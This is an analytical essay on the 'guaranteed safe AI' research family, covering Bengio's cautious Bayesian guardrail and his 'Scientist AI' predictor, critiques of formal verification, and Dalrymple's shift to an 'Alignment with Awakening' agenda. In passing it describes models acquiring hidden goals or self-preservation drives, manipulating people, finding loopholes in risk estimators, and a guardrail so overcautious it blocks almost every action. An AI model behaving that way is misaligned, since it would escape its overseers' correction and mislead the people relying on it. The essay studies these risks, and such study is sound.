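This matters more if the variants of the framework share assumptions, because they could then fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues made a similar point about backup components in a self-driving car. If two components each fail with probability 1/n, the probability that both fail is 1/n² only if their failures are independent. Similarly, if two research agendas each have an 80% chance of failing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% if they are independent, but only 20% if they depend on the same doubtful assumption and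 fail together.

The paper and the programme both came before the appointment, so the appointment did not create this group. At most, it gave an existing concentration more prestige. Whether that was dangerous depends partly on how similar Dalrymple's and Bengio's agendas were. The paper listed them as separate entries among seven central examples of the family.

### Bengio's cautious guardrail

Dalrymple wanted people to audit a world model and a computer to check proofs about it, while Bengio wanted a machine-learning system to weigh many hypotheses about the world and warn of danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the month of his appointment and works out part of the mathematics for his approach.

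They proposed a guardrail that blocks an action if the risk of harm is too high. But the true risk depends on which hypothesis is correct, which nobody knows. They imagined a committee of wise people whose hypotheses all fit the data, one of whom is right. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority can outweigh the one who correctly predicts harm. It is safer to act on the most worrying hypothesis that is still plausible.

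Take an invented example with a 5% limit on the risk of harm. Hypothesis A has a probability of 0.9 and puts the risk of an action at 0.001. Hypothesis B has a probability of 0.1 and puts the risk at 0.3. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309

The average is below 0.05, so a guardrail that used it would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses B's estimate of 0.3 and blocks the action.

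The result depends on what counts as plausible. The guardrail ranks hypotheses from most to least probable. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. B has 0.1 out of a combined 1.0, so the guardrail keeps it at any α up to 0.1, including the 0.02 assumed in the example. At α = 0.2, the guardrail would drop B, the estimate would fall to 0.001 and the action would go ahead.

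Bengio and colleagues proved that if the cutoff α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate never falls below the true risk. If A and B both started at 0.5, a cutoff of 0.02 is low enough for 95% assurance, because it is less than 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

This becomes much harder with a realistic number of hypotheses. If the true hypothesis had a prior probability of one in a million, 95% assurance would require a cutoff below one in 20 million. Many far-fetched hypotheses could then block an action, and the AI might be allowed to do almost nothing.

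Something like this happened in the researchers' simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options to earn rewards, but any reward above a threshold set off an "explosion" and ended the episode. The guardrail rejected almost everything when α was near 0, which kept both explosions and rewards low, and it rejected so little when α was near 1 that explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So the proof brought no clear practical advantage, at least in this small test.

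Bengio and colleagues listed overcaution first among their open problems. They also didn't know how to calculate the probabilities efficiently for realistic hypotheses, or how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a risk estimator learned from data.

The paper fits the guaranteed safe AI framework, with the hypotheses as the world model, harm as the specification and the risk limit as the verifier's test. But the developer doesn't have to write a precise safety rule, because the system would learn what counts as harm from data. Bengio and colleagues left how to produce such data to future work.

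### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

By 2026 Bengio was working on how to train a system whose estimates people could trust. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safety argument for the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI.

They think hidden goals come from two sources. Models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives from it, such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the models for answers that people like, which can teach the models to influence people instead of informing them.

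Scientist AI changes the training data and the training process. Most text goes in as a record that somebody said something. For example, the predictor would learn that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025, and would have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as established facts. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. It can predict that a forecast will cause a bank run, but training gives it no incentive to cause or prevent one.

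The safety argument is about how rare dangerous predictors are. To help a difficult harmful plan succeed, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that training doesn't search for them. They prove a bound of this form:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

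If all possible predictors are grouped by approximate training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the hard part is showing that the real ones are small.

The argument for a small R is the most open to dispute. A long coordinated series of dangerous errors would be extremely unlikely if each error had to arise separately, but a single hidden goal inside the network could produce all of them at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that the resulting pattern of errors, whatever its cause, would still be rare among predictors with the same training error. That is true if every pattern is about equally likely, but it is less clear for neural networks, which may produce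 some simple patterns far more often than others.

The guarantee is also narrow. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues specify what relabelling the text must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that he was extending the same mathematics to agents, which would matter a great deal because companies want to build agents.

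### Whether the agendas could fail together

Both agendas judge safety according to a model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to get strong guarantees about it.

He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that certain bugs would not make its software fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software.

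Dickson thought the worst threats from AI would be even harder to model. He argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years, whereas in 2022 a leading team could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. He doubted that AI would help enough with such modelling before it was too late. He also pointed out that a valid proof about a machine doesn't show that a physical machine matches the one in the proof.

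Ammann answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). She argued that a model can be reliable without being exact. If the specification requires a system to stay below 50 degrees, the model has to establish only that it will, not its exact temperature. For the same reason, the model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. She also rejected the choice between perfect proof and mere estimates, since the framework allows guarantees of several strengths. She argued that the approach deserved serious investment, without claiming that it would definitely succeed.

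Ammann seems right that Dickson asked for more precision than many problems need, but her answer works less well for viruses and human minds. A model can always be made more cautious by allowing for more possibilities, but eventually no useful action may pass a safety check. A commenter under Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, and what share of valuable work could be verified. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple estimated that provably safe tasks could eventually account for 5–12% of GDP. That would be a huge industry, but most uses of AI would still lack proofs of safety.

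Bengio's guardrail has the same problem when the cutoff is low, because it has to block more actions if the system has less information about the world. His 2026 paper shares another weakness with Dalrymple's approach. If the data don't reveal a hazard, even an honest predictor may rate a dangerous action as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not show whether the data are good enough.

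In other respects the two agendas would fail for different reasons. Bengio's approach fails if training produces hidden goals. Dalrymple's is much less vulnerable to this because it doesn't depend on trusting the AI. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as complementary to independent verification, with the predictor anticipating risks and other controls checking the system around it. Combining them would help against a deceptive AI, but much less against a danger missing from both models.

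The critics accepted a more modest version of Dalrymple's plan. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the May 2024 paper, wrote under Dickson's post that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. ARIA's programme has since moved in roughly this direction.

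### How many researchers work on each approach

The AI safety field has not converged on guaranteed safe AI. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, in which companies adjust a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. It estimates 50–100 for each of two branches of interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Shallow Review's entry *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, which lists ARIA and LawZero together, estimates 10–100 for that whole family of approaches.

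These figures are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. The same person can appear under several approaches, so the numbers can't be summed. The reviewers also left out public funding figures, according to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, so the review can't show how money is distributed. Some of Arb's staff later co-wrote Bengio's 2026 paper, though it's hard to see how that would have affected these estimates. Even at the top of its range, guaranteed safe AI would have a fifth as many people as iterative alignment.

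Bengio uses the same concern about convergence to argue for his own work. He told Wiblin it would be "foolish" to put all the money into one approach, meaning patching current systems.

Convergence is a more serious possibility within guaranteed safe AI. ARIA's £59 million over four years would pay for about 100 researchers at £150,000 a year each, which matches the highest estimate of how many people work on the whole family of approaches. A researcher pursuing a variant that Dalrymple disliked may have had few other funders. ARIA is less likely to have taken money from other kinds of safety research, because it funds many sciences and might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to AI.

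In his 2010 work on "transient diversity", the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied when early agreement among scientists does damage. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, one of which is better, and learn from their own and their contacts' results. If everyone sees everyone else's results, they may all abandon the better method after a run of unlucky results. Nobody then produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups whose members have fewer contacts take longer to agree but more often choose correctly. Strong initial opinions can also help, because they keep people working on a method that looks unpromising. But scientists who have both few contacts and strong initial opinions can disagree for too long.

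By this standard, Bengio's commitment to a minority approach probably makes the wider field more diverse. ARIA's plan for the machine-learning area was riskier because ARIA intended to fund a single organisation. If that team had got poor results, it would have been hard to tell whether the approach or the team was at fault.

### How the collaborators diverged

The collaborators soon moved on to different work. ARIA's programme shifted to verification tools and cybersecurity, and Bengio concentrated on Scientist AI. Dalrymple changed his mind the most. In April 2026 he announced an agenda called "Alignment with Awakening", which aims to cultivate wisdom in AI systems so that they are good of their own accord.

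The Cognitive Revolution reported two main reasons for Dalrymple's change of view. He had concluded that an international agreement to slow frontier AI was no longer feasible, citing China's efforts to overcome its shortage of advanced chips, though he still thought the United States and China could agree to restrict misuse. He had also asked each new model questions meant to test its wisdom, and in 2025 some models began to answer well. His estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe had fallen from over 70% in 2022 to under 5%. An AI model wrote the episode's introduction and the transcript was generated automatically, so details may be slightly off, but the change of view is clear.

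Dalrymple still sees a use for formal proofs. He expects both dangerous and well-meaning AI systems to exist in large numbers, and thinks the well-meaning ones could use proofs to establish trust and defend themselves together. But he admits he cannot pass on his evidence that models are becoming wise, because it comes from his own conversations with them. A model that had only learned to sound wise might have given him the same answers.

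Dalrymple and Bengio now disagree fundamentally about what kind of AI to build. Bengio wants a predictor with no preferences about what happens, while Dalrymple wants AI systems with strong ones. Dalrymple's agenda also gives those systems a growing role in designing the next generation, whereas Bengio has asked companies not to let untrusted AI design its successors.

Less than two years after the joint framework paper came out, its lead author had moved to a very different approach, and Bengio's post at ARIA had not prevented it. This is good evidence that the framework did not commit its authors to one approach, but weaker evidence that the early concentration on it was harmless. For about a year and a half, people seeking ARIA funding for AI safety had to work within one framework, and some teams spent months planning an organisation that ARIA never funded.

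When the collaborators parted, Dalrymple was responding to faster AI progress, international politics and his own impressions of new models, while Bengio has said that his growing confidence came mostly from his mathematical work. They did not part because they had tested their approaches against each other, and neither has shown that his new approach works on a frontier system.

If Bengio's reputation narrows research in future, it is more likely to do so through LawZero. He leads research there instead of advising someone else, and LawZero's new government funding could far exceed Safeguarded AI's whole budget.
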